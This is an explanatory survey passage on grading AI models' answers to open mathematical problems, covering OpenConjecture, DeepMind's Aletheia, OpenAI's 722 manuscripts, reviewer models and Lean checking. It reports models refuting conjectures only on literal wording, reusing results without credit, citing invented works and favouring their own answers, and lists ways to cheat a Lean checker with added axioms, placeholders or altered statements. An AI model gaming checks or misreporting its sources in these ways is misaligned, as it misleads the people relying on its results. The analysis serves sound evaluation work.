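Mathematicians often mean to exclude trivial cases from a statement without saying so. Group theory has an example, though it is not one from the study. A group is a set with an operation that combines its elements, as addition combines whole numbers. It is a standard fact that if the number of elements in a group is a power of a prime p, the group has a subgroup (a group contained in it) with exactly p elements. This fails for the trivial group, which meets the condition because p⁰ = 1 but has only one element. Someone who offers the trivial group as a counterexample has shown only that the statement should say "nontrivial group".

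Several answers in the OpenConjecture test seem to have been of this type, besides the one that used the trivial group. One was a graph with a single vertex, described as a "literal counterexample". For some conjectures in combinatorics, the models offered the five-cycle or the complete graph on five vertices, in which every two vertices are joined by an edge.

A simple counterexample may still be valid. For instance, the five-cycle correctly answers the solved problem in the eight-prompt graph theory study. Jenne and colleagues also point out that authors sometimes publish conjectures that nobody has seriously worked on, so the first thing a specialist tries could refute them. Judging whether a small example is a real refutation or a technicality requires knowing what the authors meant.

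Both prompts told the model to read the conjecture in the spirit its authors intended. The models seem to have detected loose wording in some conjectures, but they still returned the verdict "counterexample". Some answers included a paragraph headed "Scope", which stated that the example refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated", and many of these also listed changes to the wording that would exclude the example. The researchers think that in at least some cases the changed version was the one the conjecture's authors had meant.

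The choice of verdicts probably contributed. The first prompt allowed only "proof", "counterexample" or "unresolved", and none of these fits a conjecture that is false as written but may be true as intended. The prompt defined a counterexample as an explicit object with a complete check that it violates the conjecture, and the trivial group can meet that definition. Adding a fourth verdict for misstated conjectures, and telling the model to continue with the corrected version, would probably help more than a general appeal to the intended meaning.

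The review did not remove these answers either. To approve a counterexample, the reviewer model had to confirm that it met every condition in the conjecture and violated the conclusion, which again tests the literal wording. The researchers asked about the authors' intentions separately. In a significant portion of the cases from the first two passes, the model judged it plausible that the authors had silently excluded the counterexample. One assessment attributed the failure to "a convention mismatch", and another to a missing hypothesis about the geometric objects involved. The 84% pass rate therefore includes answers that refute only the wording.

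Some of the missing conditions may have been in the papers. In the second and third passes, the model received only extracts selected by GPT-5.6 Luna. Another model often judged these extracts insufficient, even after the researchers revised the instructions for selecting them and tried stronger models. Authors may state an assumption once in the introduction, or omit it because everyone in their field takes it for granted. But the model in the first pass had the full paper and still produced many such counterexamples, so lost context explains only part of the problem.

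*Beyond Compilation* (2026), which tests how faithfully models translate mathematical statements into Lean, flags 18 statements in its own material that are false as written in the source, lack necessary context or rely on an undefined term. One of the false statements concerns "any proper normal subgroup" and fails for the trivial subgroup. Two others fail when one of the spaces involved is empty.

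Misstated conjectures are also likely to be overrepresented among the resolved ones. Adamczewski makes this point about formal statements, because he expects errors in them to make a conjecture easier to resolve. The same should hold for conjectures stated in ordinary language, since the model can resolve a misstated one just by noticing the gap in its wording. A high success rate on unvetted conjectures may therefore partly reflect careless wording.

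A person can fix a problem's wording before or after a model attempts it. When a question on Bloom's site was vague, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the version that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest, before giving it to any model. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a later correction. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, but the proof settled only one reading of the vague problem. Participants in the site's forum worked out which version they considered the real problem. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to that version, and the problem now counts as fully solved. In the OpenConjecture test, a literal counterexample ended the work on a conjecture, so no model attempted the version that was probably intended.

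### How new the answers were

The researchers rated the counterexamples using categories based partly on a list of search methods by the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers. The list, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026), begins with off-the-shelf examples, which a specialist would try on any new statement in the field. For a conjecture about voting rules, these might include majority rule and a dictatorship, in which one voter decides everything. The list continues with examples built from these by standard methods, such as combining two of them. The researchers added two higher ratings, one for a nontrivial modification of known ingredients and one for a genuinely novel object.

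The model that found each counterexample also rated its novelty in a new session. It was told to assume the counterexample was correct, search the web before choosing a category, and not invent citations. In the first two passes, it rated about 60% of the approved counterexamples as off-the-shelf and the rest as standard constructions. In the third, it rated five of the six as nontrivial modifications. It rated none as genuinely novel in any pass.

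The higher ratings in the third pass make sense, since easy examples could already have been found in the first two. The third-pass answers were also longer, and confirming their examples more often required a difficult argument. But six examples are very few, and the judge had changed here too. GPT-6 Astra Pro may rate its own work more generously than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

The sample also bears on whether language models are especially good at finding counterexamples, a question Gowers discusses. He notes that almost all the most famous problems models had solved by August 2026 were settled by a counterexample, and suggests that models may be good at trying many fairly standard ideas until one works. The imbalance was much smaller in this random sample, with 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Silently excluding just 15 of those counterexamples would have erased the lead. The pattern among famous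 results may therefore depend partly on which problems people tried and which successes they announced.

The researchers found that a surprising number of the conjectures proved in the first pass had already been settled, either in a revised version of the original preprint or in a later one by other people. Two rounds of screening by language models had not removed them. Nine of the classified proofs were of conjectures that a later preprint had settled, and three of those nine included an independent argument. Other proofs followed almost immediately from known results.

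Finding an existing proof is useful to anyone who wants the answer, and the first prompt told the model to report and cite one. But it is not the same as proving an open conjecture, as the episode with GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems showed. The researchers labelled a third group of proofs as apparently original, based on the reviewer model's reports and their own reading, but they are not specialists, and a specialist might recognise some of the arguments. In the later passes, the model could not search for an existing proof and was told not to discuss the literature, so it was less likely to report one.

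In seven of the third pass's 11 proofs, the model reused results from the first two passes without acknowledging their source. The other four took a different approach. The prompt had told the model to check the earlier attempts before relying on them, but it did not ask the model to say what it had taken from them.

This matters less than taking an argument from a mathematician, as three systems did with Richard Schwartz's proof in First Proof, because the earlier attempts also came from OpenAI's models. But it could hide a human source. If the first attempt takes a lemma from a preprint and cites it, the third might repeat the lemma and its proof without the citation, and a reader who sees only the final proof would credit the lemma to the model. The researchers do not report whether this happened. A team that hands work from one pass to the next could guard against it by requiring each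 reused result to keep its original reference.

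## Running a model over hundreds or thousands of open problems

The OpenConjecture test covered 200 conjectures, but two AI developers have run their own models over much longer lists. Google DeepMind gave its research agent Aletheia 700 of Erdős's problems and got 13 correct answers to the questions Erdős had in mind. Solutions to most of those 13 problems already existed. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, not all of them full solutions.

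The success rate of such a run depends heavily on the definition of success and the choice of denominator. Correct calculations from DeepMind's figures can give either 31.5% or less than 1%.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia on 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. Aletheia's verifier approved answers to 212 of them. A first round of human checking cut these to 27, and closer study left 13. The final grades cover 200 of the 212 answers because 12 were ambiguous.

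| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given to Aletheia | 700 | 100% | |
| Approved by the verifier | 212 | 30.3% | |
| Graded by people | 200 | 28.6% | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Apparently new, according to the abstract | 5 | 0.7% | 2.5% |

We should divide by 700 to find what share of the problems Aletheia can solve, and by 200 to help a mathematician decide whether to read an approved answer. About one in 15 approved answers correctly answers the intended question. The verifier may also have rejected some correct proofs among the other 488 problems, so Aletheia may have solved more than 13.

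The verifier looks much worse here than on DeepMind's PhD-level exercises, where Aletheia returned answers to fewer than 60% of the problems and more than 82% of those answers were correct. But it may have worked just as well as before. Suppose a verifier approves 90% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones (both figures are invented):

- If 50 of 100 drafts are correct, it approves 45 correct and 10 wrong ones, so 82% of the approved drafts are correct.
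- If 10 of 100 drafts are correct, it approves 9 correct and 18 wrong ones, so only 33% are correct.

This imaginary verifier approves 55% of the drafts in the first case and 27% in the second, also close to the rates in DeepMind's two tests. Research proofs may also be harder to check, but the rarity of correct drafts could explain the drop by itself. For 82% of approved drafts to be correct on the harder problems too, the verifier would have to approve only about 2% of wrong drafts instead of 20%. Anyone who runs a model over a long list of hard problems should therefore expect most approved answers to be wrong, unless the checking is extremely strict.

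### Answers to the question as listed

Even some of the 13 answers to the intended questions were borderline. Problem 654 asks whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have almost n different distances to the others.

Aletheia showed that the answer is no. It put half of the n points on each of two perpendicular lines, in mirror-image pairs about the crossing. Both members of a pair are equally far from any point on the other line, so the n/2 points on that pair's line give only n/4 different distances. The points on its own line add at most n/2 − 1, so every point has fewer than 3n/4 different distances to the others. Aletheia used powers of 2 as the distances from the crossing on one line and powers of 3 on the other, to keep any four points from lying on a circle.

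This settles the problem as stated on the website. But Erdős had elsewhere posed a version in which no three points may lie on a line, which excludes Aletheia's arrangement. Aletheia identified the extra condition and also attempted that version, but its answer was wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore count Problem 654 as only partly solved.

Erdős himself made the mistake in Problem 75, which concerns graphs with infinitely many vertices. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as listed, and another internal model solved a stronger version. External experts then told the team that the listed problem was not the intended one. The website had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out a condition on the number of vertices, although he had stated the problem properly in two other papers. An instruction to follow the intended meaning, like the one in the OpenConjecture prompts,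 would have helped only if the model had also found one of those papers.

### Open problems with published solutions

Feng and colleagues sort the 13 answers by how new they were.

| Kind of answer | Erdős problems |
|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 |
| New solution to one part | 654, 1040 |
| Aletheia's own solution, but a person had found one before | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
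| Existing solution that Aletheia located | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

This makes four new answers and nine old ones, although the paper's abstract lists five new and eight old. Only two of the 700 problems (0.3%) received a complete solution that seems to be new.

The better of the two is probably the solution to Problem 1051. Aletheia proved that the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + ... is irrational whenever a₁, a₂, a₃, ... is a growing sequence of whole numbers in which each term has at least roughly twice as many digits as the one before. Kevin Barreto formalised the proof in Lean, and a follow-up paper generalises it considerably.

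A problem can stay on a list of open problems for years after somebody has solved it, and mathematicians had wasted effort on such problems. Erdős's problems are hard to track because he wrote more than 1,500 papers and left his questions in many disorganised places, as Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Using GPT-5, they found ten published solutions, presumably the ones that Kevin Weil had announced as new, and notable partial results on ten other problems.

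The solutions that Feng and colleagues came across were in all sorts of places:

- Bannai and Bannai answered Problem 1089 in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question.
- Problem 333 follows at once from a theorem that Erdős himself had published with D. J. Newman before he posed the problem.
- Adam Sheffer had posted essentially the same result as Aletheia's on Problem 659 on his blog in 2014.
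- Paul O'Donnell's 1999 thesis at Rutgers settles Problem 705.

Problem 397 had even been a contest question. It concerns the numbers C(m), the number of ways to choose m things from 2m, which begin 2, 6, 20, 70. Erdős asked whether products of different numbers from this list can be equal in only finitely many ways. Aletheia found a formula that gives infinitely many examples, starting with

C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49).

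According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, this was Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person on a contest forum had called it "too easy".

Feng and colleagues conclude that the 13 problems they resolved had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". This seems right, but it doesn't show that the other 687 are also easy.

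### Reproducing an argument without credit

A model may also reproduce an argument from its training data without citing it, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to see whether it had taken its solutions directly from the earlier sources. The logs can show which pages the model opened during the run, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect arguments it had reproduced from its training data.

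On Problem 1089, Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper that contains the solution, but it mentioned the 1983 sequel many times in its reasoning, and the two papers have nearly the same bibliographic details. Feng and colleagues think subconscious plagiarism is very likely in this case.

Problem 935 is a much better candidate for an independent rediscovery. The team first listed it as new, but within a week of the paper's release, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that he had posted the same construction in November 2025, in a comment on a different Erdős problem. Aletheia had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the base model's training data. Experts know this kind of argument well, so two people, or a person and a model, could easily arrive at it separately.

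A ban on invented references would not have changed either case, nor the one in First Proof where three systems borrowed a proof from Schwartz. Aletheia also made citation errors in this run, such as giving publication details for an unpublished paper. Searching for earlier solutions after the proof is finished seems more promising, since the searcher then knows which argument to look for. But even 24 authors and their expert graders missed van Doorn's comment.

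### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model. It organised them into 372 groups of results and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. This set-up is simpler than Aletheia's loop or the 64 agents OpenAI allowed for the cycle double cover conjecture.

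Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, which includes both results that OpenAI said resolve a problem and those it said make substantial progress on one. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and claims to have solved special cases of another 27%. The remaining 10% presumably involve other kinds of progress.

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
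|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |

A special case can be far easier than the whole problem. In the Erdős–Straus conjecture, for example, which is about writing 4/n as a sum of three different unit fractions, even values of n are easy. We can write n = 2k and use

4/n = 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + 1/(k(k + 1)).

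This one line covers half of all the cases but none of the difficult ones. OpenAI's special cases are surely more substantial, but counting them as full solutions mixes two very different achievements.

The number of manuscripts is an even worse numerator, because there are nearly two manuscripts for each problem they address. Dividing 722 by 4,000 would give 18%, which counts some problems more than once.

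OpenAI's 9.3% is close to the 9.0% of Erdős problems for which DeepMind's Aletheia gave a technically correct answer, but this is a coincidence. DeepMind calculated its figure after human grading, and it includes 50 answers to unintended questions. OpenAI's figure includes partial results and proofs that no outside expert had graded before the release. The two lists of problems also differ, so the figures can't be used to tell which system is better.

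### The limits of a 5.9% success rate

The 5.9% is a reasonable estimate of the share of problems that OpenAI considers solved, though the denominator is rounded. If the true number of problems were 3,500 or 4,500, the rate would be 6.7% or 5.2%. The rate also depends on how OpenAI chose the problems, which is a more serious difficulty than the rounding. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. We can't tell from the two rates whether the model got better or worse unless both runs used the same problems and the same budget.

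Leech and colleagues report apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. That is 18%, about three times the overall rate for full solutions. The rate may be higher because well-known problems have clearer statements and more earlier work to build on, or because OpenAI put more effort into them.

At least one famous result received special treatment. OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI's description of the release separates this proof from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that the proof needed far more computing. The proof shows what the model can do, but it should not count toward a success rate for one prompt and a few hours of work.

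Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a result usually costs $100 to $1,000, not counting failed attempts. They base this on OpenAI's estimate of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI tried 4,000 problems and got 234 full solutions, or about one for every 17 problems. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000.

OpenAI disclosed less about its August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented ten selected results. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not say how many other problems had cost as much and gone unsolved. Ten solutions out of 12 attempts would be astonishing, while ten out of 4,000 would be a much smaller achievement than the October release.

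Some researchers count attempts instead of problems, which can change the success rate even more. If a model tries each of 100 problems ten times and solves 50 of them exactly once, it succeeds on 50% of the problems but in only 5% of the attempts. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that takes open questions from research papers and tries to answer them without human guidance. It made 3,800 attempts across four experiments, but that figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 4,000 problems without knowing how many times the system tried each question.

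### What OpenAI told the model

The figure of 4,000 problems gives at least a rough failure rate, so Marcus (2026) overstated the case in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* when objecting that "We know nothing about the failure rate". Marcus's complaint that OpenAI had not explained its procedure was better founded. We can't tell from 372 and 4,000 how many of the other 3,600 or so attempts ended with the model reporting failure, and how many ended with a false proof that a person or program rejected.

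For this question, whether a model abstains or returns a false proof when it can't solve a problem matters more than its success rate. A mathematician would find a model very useful if it abstained 3,600 times, but would need an excellent checker to get any use from one that returned 3,600 false proofs.

The prompt could at least show whether OpenAI allowed the model to abstain and whether it required the model to cite its sources. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI released ten prompts, along with condensed summaries of the model's attempts. But ten prompts from successful runs can't show whether their wording helped, because the model may have received the same wording on the problems it failed to solve. To judge the effect of the instructions, outsiders would need the prompts and answers from a random sample of the 4,000 problems, and OpenAI would need to have varied the instructions.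 With a list this long, it could have picked half of the problems at random and explicitly allowed the model to give up on those, at almost no extra cost.

### Withdrawals and unchecked proofs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on a construction from it. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs by 10 October. They consider this normal for mathematics at the frontier.

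Together, these make 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, if each repair concerned a different one. This is a minimum for the true error rate, because it counts only errors that people had found and corrected within four days. Estimating the true rate would require checking a random sample of the manuscripts.

The withdrawals also show that some of the results depend on others. Another manuscript in the release gives a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it. If each of the three manuscripts independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the whole argument would have only an 86% chance of being correct.

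A Lean proof would remove most of this doubt. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 papers, or around 325, came with some Lean code, and that the three withdrawn papers did not. But the code may not cover a paper's main result. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from the same blog post that counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem.

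One of these papers claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did. Without the 38, about 252 theorems remain, and Xena warns that nobody has systematically run the tests needed to establish what the code proves.

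Readers depend on experts to check the roughly 400 papers without Lean code. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that OpenAI cautioned that results without a formal proof may contain mistakes. At the rate of First Proof's second batch, these papers would need about 300 referees, and some of them are probably much longer than First Proof's answers.

DeepMind employed people to grade its candidates before publishing, while OpenAI left much of this work to the mathematical community. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagrees in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He notes that the sentence was widely mocked and that the group speaks only for its own members, though he also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

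### Credit and duplication in the OpenAI release

OpenAI published the papers with rules for revisions and citations, after taking advice from a group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company also promised to improve the citations and exposition in future releases. We can't tell from this promise how many of the 722 papers leave out a source.

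Quite a few references are probably missing. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model from the same autumn, cited inadequately in most of its answers in First Proof's third batch, and Lean can't detect a missing reference.

Duplication is harder to predict. At least eight of DeepMind's 13 answers had an earlier solution, but that share probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's best-known results, because specialists would have noticed if somebody had already settled a famous problem. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the theorem about the zeta function a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH [the Riemann hypothesis]".

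The risk is greater for the obscure problems on OpenAI's list. DeepMind's experience suggests that a model is also most likely to solve problems of this kind. The rate of new full solutions would fall from 5.9% to 5.3% if a tenth of the 234 full solutions turned out to have been in the literature already, and to 2.9% if half did.

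## Checking answers without a key: reviewer models and formal proof

OpenAI's October 2026 release left mathematicians with roughly 400 papers to check by hand, and no evaluation can recruit that many referees for every new model. The two main ways to grade answers to unsolved problems automatically are reviewer models and formal proof checkers. A reviewer model can read any answer in ordinary language, but when right answers are rare, most of the answers it accepts may be wrong. A formal proof checker almost never accepts a false proof, but it can only check what a model can write in Lean, and it cannot verify that the formal problem is the one mathematicians had in mind.

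### UQ: questions that nobody on Stack Exchange answered

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, tested models on questions from Stack Exchange, a network of websites where people ask questions and vote on them. They started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites and narrowed them down in three stages:

- Fixed rules removed questions that were less than two years old, had few views or votes, or had received any answer at all. This left 33,916.
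- GPT-4o attempted each remaining question, and a second model, o4-mini, judged the question and the attempt. A question survived if it was clear, objective and solvable in principle, and if o4-mini thought that GPT-4o had probably got it wrong and that experts might well fail too. This left 7,685.
- People chose the final 500, though for many sites they simply took the top-ranked questions.

Most of the 500 questions are about science or technology, including many about mathematics, but some are about history or science fiction. A question may have gone unanswered only because nobody who knew the answer saw it, so an unanswered question isn't always an open problem.

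The reviewer, which Nie and colleagues call a validator, applies three checks. First, a model works out what question the answer seems to address and compares it with the original question. This should catch an answer to an easier question, much like QED's comparison of a proof's claim with the original problem. Second, the model looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors. Third, it judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each check runs three times, and a single rejection fails the answer.

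The UQ questions have no known answers, so the researchers tested the reviewer models on 500 answers to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard test with an answer key.

| Reviewer | Verdicts that were correct | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers that it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one simple question | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all three checks | 73.2% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
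| o3, one simple question | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, all three checks | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all three checks, both must accept | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% |

The first column is misleading. The percentages imply that about 65 of the 500 answers were correct, so a program that rejected everything would have given the right verdict 87% of the time, which is better than any reviewer in the table. The best reviewer accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were correct, and rejected the other 49 correct answers.

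The combined checks removed many bad answers. With one simple question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted about 386 of the 435 wrong answers, while the strictest reviewer accepted 24. But more checking does not always help. When Nie and colleagues used o3 to run each check five times instead of three, the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 31.0% to 26.2%, because the extra runs removed a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

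Reviewers that asked only a simple question also overrated certain models. Gemini favoured its own answers, and OpenAI's models overrated one another. The three-check process with o3 largely removed this bias. The OpenConjecture study's 84% pass rate may be inflated by the same bias, since each model reviewed its own answers. When Nie and colleagues ranked five models using six reviewers, four of the five came first under at least one reviewer, so a weak reviewer is unreliable even for comparing models.

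At least one model gave an answer that passed the checks on 144 of the 500 unanswered questions. o3-pro had the most passes, with 75. Experts, including some of the people who had asked the questions, then checked answers to 91 of the 144 and confirmed ten, six of them in mathematics. The true share of correct answers is probably somewhat higher than this 11%, because showing that an answer is wrong is easier than showing that it is right, which left too many wrong answers among those checked.

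In UQ, answers often cited works that do not exist, and the reviewer missed them. It checked for factual errors, but it relied on models that were not built for browsing the web. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that models are poor at recognising false references from memory. The models in UQ date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better, especially with a search tool. Even so, a reviewer model needs a way to look up sources to enforce a rule against invented ones.

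### Why abstention matters even with a good reviewer

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 open problems and gets 20 (2%) right. Suppose also that a reviewer much better than any in the UQ experiments accepts 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. It accepts 19 right answers and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 28% of the accepted answers are right (19 of 68).

Suppose the same model abstains on four fifths of its wrong attempts. It submits 196 wrong answers instead of 980, and the reviewer accepts about ten of them. The share of accepted answers that are right rises to 66%, although neither the reviewer nor the model's mathematics has improved. To get the same result without abstention, the reviewer would have to accept only 1% of wrong answers instead of 5%.

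| What the model does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits every attempt | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Abstains on four fifths of wrong attempts | 19 | about 10 | 66% |
| Abstains on four fifths of wrong attempts and half of right ones | about 10 | about 10 | 49% |
| Abstains on four fifths of all attempts at random | about 4 | about 10 | 28% |

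The last row shows that abstaining often is not enough. The model has to abstain more often when it would otherwise be wrong. An instruction that makes it give up at random only loses right answers.

The 66% is also optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer would have accepted the withdrawn attempts as often as the ones the model still submits. A model would probably withdraw the attempts with obvious gaps, and the reviewer would have rejected most of those anyway. If the reviewer would have accepted only ten of the 784 withdrawn attempts, it still accepts 39 wrong answers, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises only to 33%. Abstaining is therefore most useful on convincing proofs with a hidden flaw, such as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof of Guth's problem in First Proof, which relied on a theorem that the cited paper does not contain.

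### Grading a solution by what it helps to solve

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a solution is useful instead of asking a model whether it looks right. A model is given the solution as a worked example and asked to solve related questions whose answers are known. The solution's score is the model's average success rate on these questions, which should be higher if the solution contains a sound method.

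Suppose a model tries two related questions 32 times each, first with solution A as the example and then with solution B. With A, it gets 24 and 16 attempts right, so A scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. With B, it gets 8 and 4 right, so B scores about 0.19. A is therefore more likely to be correct, although nobody has read either solution.

One question in the study amounts to counting certain "cells" in a type D₈ Coxeter group, an algebraic structure. The correct answer is 11,504. Confusing the cells with another kind of object leads to a plausible but wrong solution, with the answer 170. A related question involves the same count for a group of type E₇, and a model that copied the wrong solution's method would probably make the same mistake there.

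Son and colleagues tested this on 70 research-level problems written by university faculty, with 122 variants serving as the related questions. Each original problem came with one human solution and nine by language models, and half of the ten were right. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the top-scoring solution was right 76.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% when the same model judged the solutions directly. A right solution outscored a wrong one 79.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% under direct judging. The researchers ran both methods 64 times per solution, so the improvement did not come from extra computing.

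They also examined 112 wrong solutions that the new method scored below average but the judge scored above average. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need, and 31% relied on outside results without deriving them or stating their conditions. One solution called a claim "a known result" without giving the exact theorem. This closely resembles the premise smuggling that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe. An appeal to authority may raise the judge's score, but it gives a model little to reuse on the next question.

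The method has drawbacks for open problems. Someone has to find related questions with known answers, and Son and colleagues paid authors about $600 per problem for a package of questions and solutions. They found that language models can also write usable related questions, but the questions don't help if they are so easy that the model solves them whatever solution it sees, or so hard that it always fails. On a set of easier contest problems, the ordinary judge did better, choosing a right solution 93.5% of the time against 85.6% for this method.

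The study also used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, which makes it much easier to pick a right one. On an open problem, every candidate may be wrong, so even the best one may not be a valid proof. Son and colleagues have not yet tested the method on open problems.

### OEIS Open: proofs that Lean can check

Adamczewski's OEIS Open requires a Lean proof of each conjecture or of its negation, so it doesn't need to judge proofs written in prose. The conjectures come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A Google DeepMind team had used Gemini to pick 500 of them from a list of 2,649 and translate them into Lean, and OEIS Open uses 492 of these.

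With $50 per attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. DeepMind's far more elaborate system had resolved 44 conjectures. On OEIS Open Lite, a random subset of 100 conjectures, Claude Fable 5 reached 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43% with $200 per attempt. Adamczewski reports that the success rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

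One of the cheaper successes, which cost about $4, disproved a conjecture about numbers whose prime factors all end in the same digit, such as 39 = 3 × 13. The conjecture was that 150 such numbers can be found in arithmetic progression with a step of at most 2,025. But if neither 2 nor 3 divides the step, some of the 150 terms are multiples of 6, which don't qualify because 2 and 3 are different digits. The same argument works for any two primes with different last digits and a product of at most 150. Applying it to several pairs shows that the step must be divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and by 11 or 13 as well. The smallest possible step is therefore 2,310, which is more than 2,025.

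Access to 476,000 mathematics papers did not raise scores on OEIS Open Lite, perhaps partly because a Lean proof cannot rely on a citation. A model that finds the right theorem can cite it in an ordinary proof, but in Lean it has to prove that theorem too, unless Lean's library already contains it.

### How the checker blocks shortcuts

A model could cheat even when Lean checks its proof, because it controls its own copy of Lean while it works and could change the problem, add an assumption or switch off part of the checking. Adamczewski therefore takes only the proof text from the model's workspace, compiles it with a clean copy of Lean and runs a separate checker on the result. The examples below, invented for the Erdős–Straus conjecture about 4/n, show how this blocks the obvious ways to cheat.

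| Shortcut | Invented example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented lemma | "By a theorem of Harlow, every odd n works" | Lean cannot find the theorem, so the proof does not compile |
| Unproved step | Writing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof | Lean treats it as an extra axiom, and the checker allows only the three standard ones |
| Added axiom | Declaring as an axiom that every prime n works | The same check on axioms |
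| Altered statement | Proving the claim only for even n | The theorem must match the checker's own copy exactly |
| Redefined term | Changing the definition of a unit fraction so that every fraction counts | Definitions used in the statement must also match |
| Disabled checking | Adding a result without sending it through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step | The checker sends the whole proof through the kernel again |

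In this set-up, the checker rejects proofs that rely on invented lemmas, whether or not the prompt forbids them, so false claims never reach the reader. In the earlier example with 1,000 attempts, suppose the model could write only half of its 20 right proofs in Lean. The checker would accept only those ten, while the reviewer model accepted 19 right answers along with 49 wrong ones that a reader would have to find and discard.

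The choice of checker still matters slightly. Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers. Comparator rejected submissions for five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that had exceeded the first checker's computing limits, so the total fell from 147 to 144.

### When the formal statement is wrong

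A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original conjecture. Some statements in OEIS Open don't match their conjectures. Adamczewski used DeepMind's translations unchanged, and soon heard about errors after announcing the results on an integer-sequence mailing list.

Adamczewski (2026), in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, agreed with two members who had found faulty disproofs. One rested on a formal statement in which two sequences had been confused. The other used n = 0 to disprove a conjecture that a sequence is defined for every positive n. The formal version had included zero by mistake, so the disproof was valid for that version but not for the original conjecture. A model's later English version of the proof included a note about this mistake, but the benchmark had no separate category for such cases.

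The paper's list of results includes another example. Neil Sloane had conjectured that, apart from a shift in the numbering, one sequence matches another shown in a figure in someone else's paper. The formal version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the model only had to prove that a sequence equals itself, which it did for $3.

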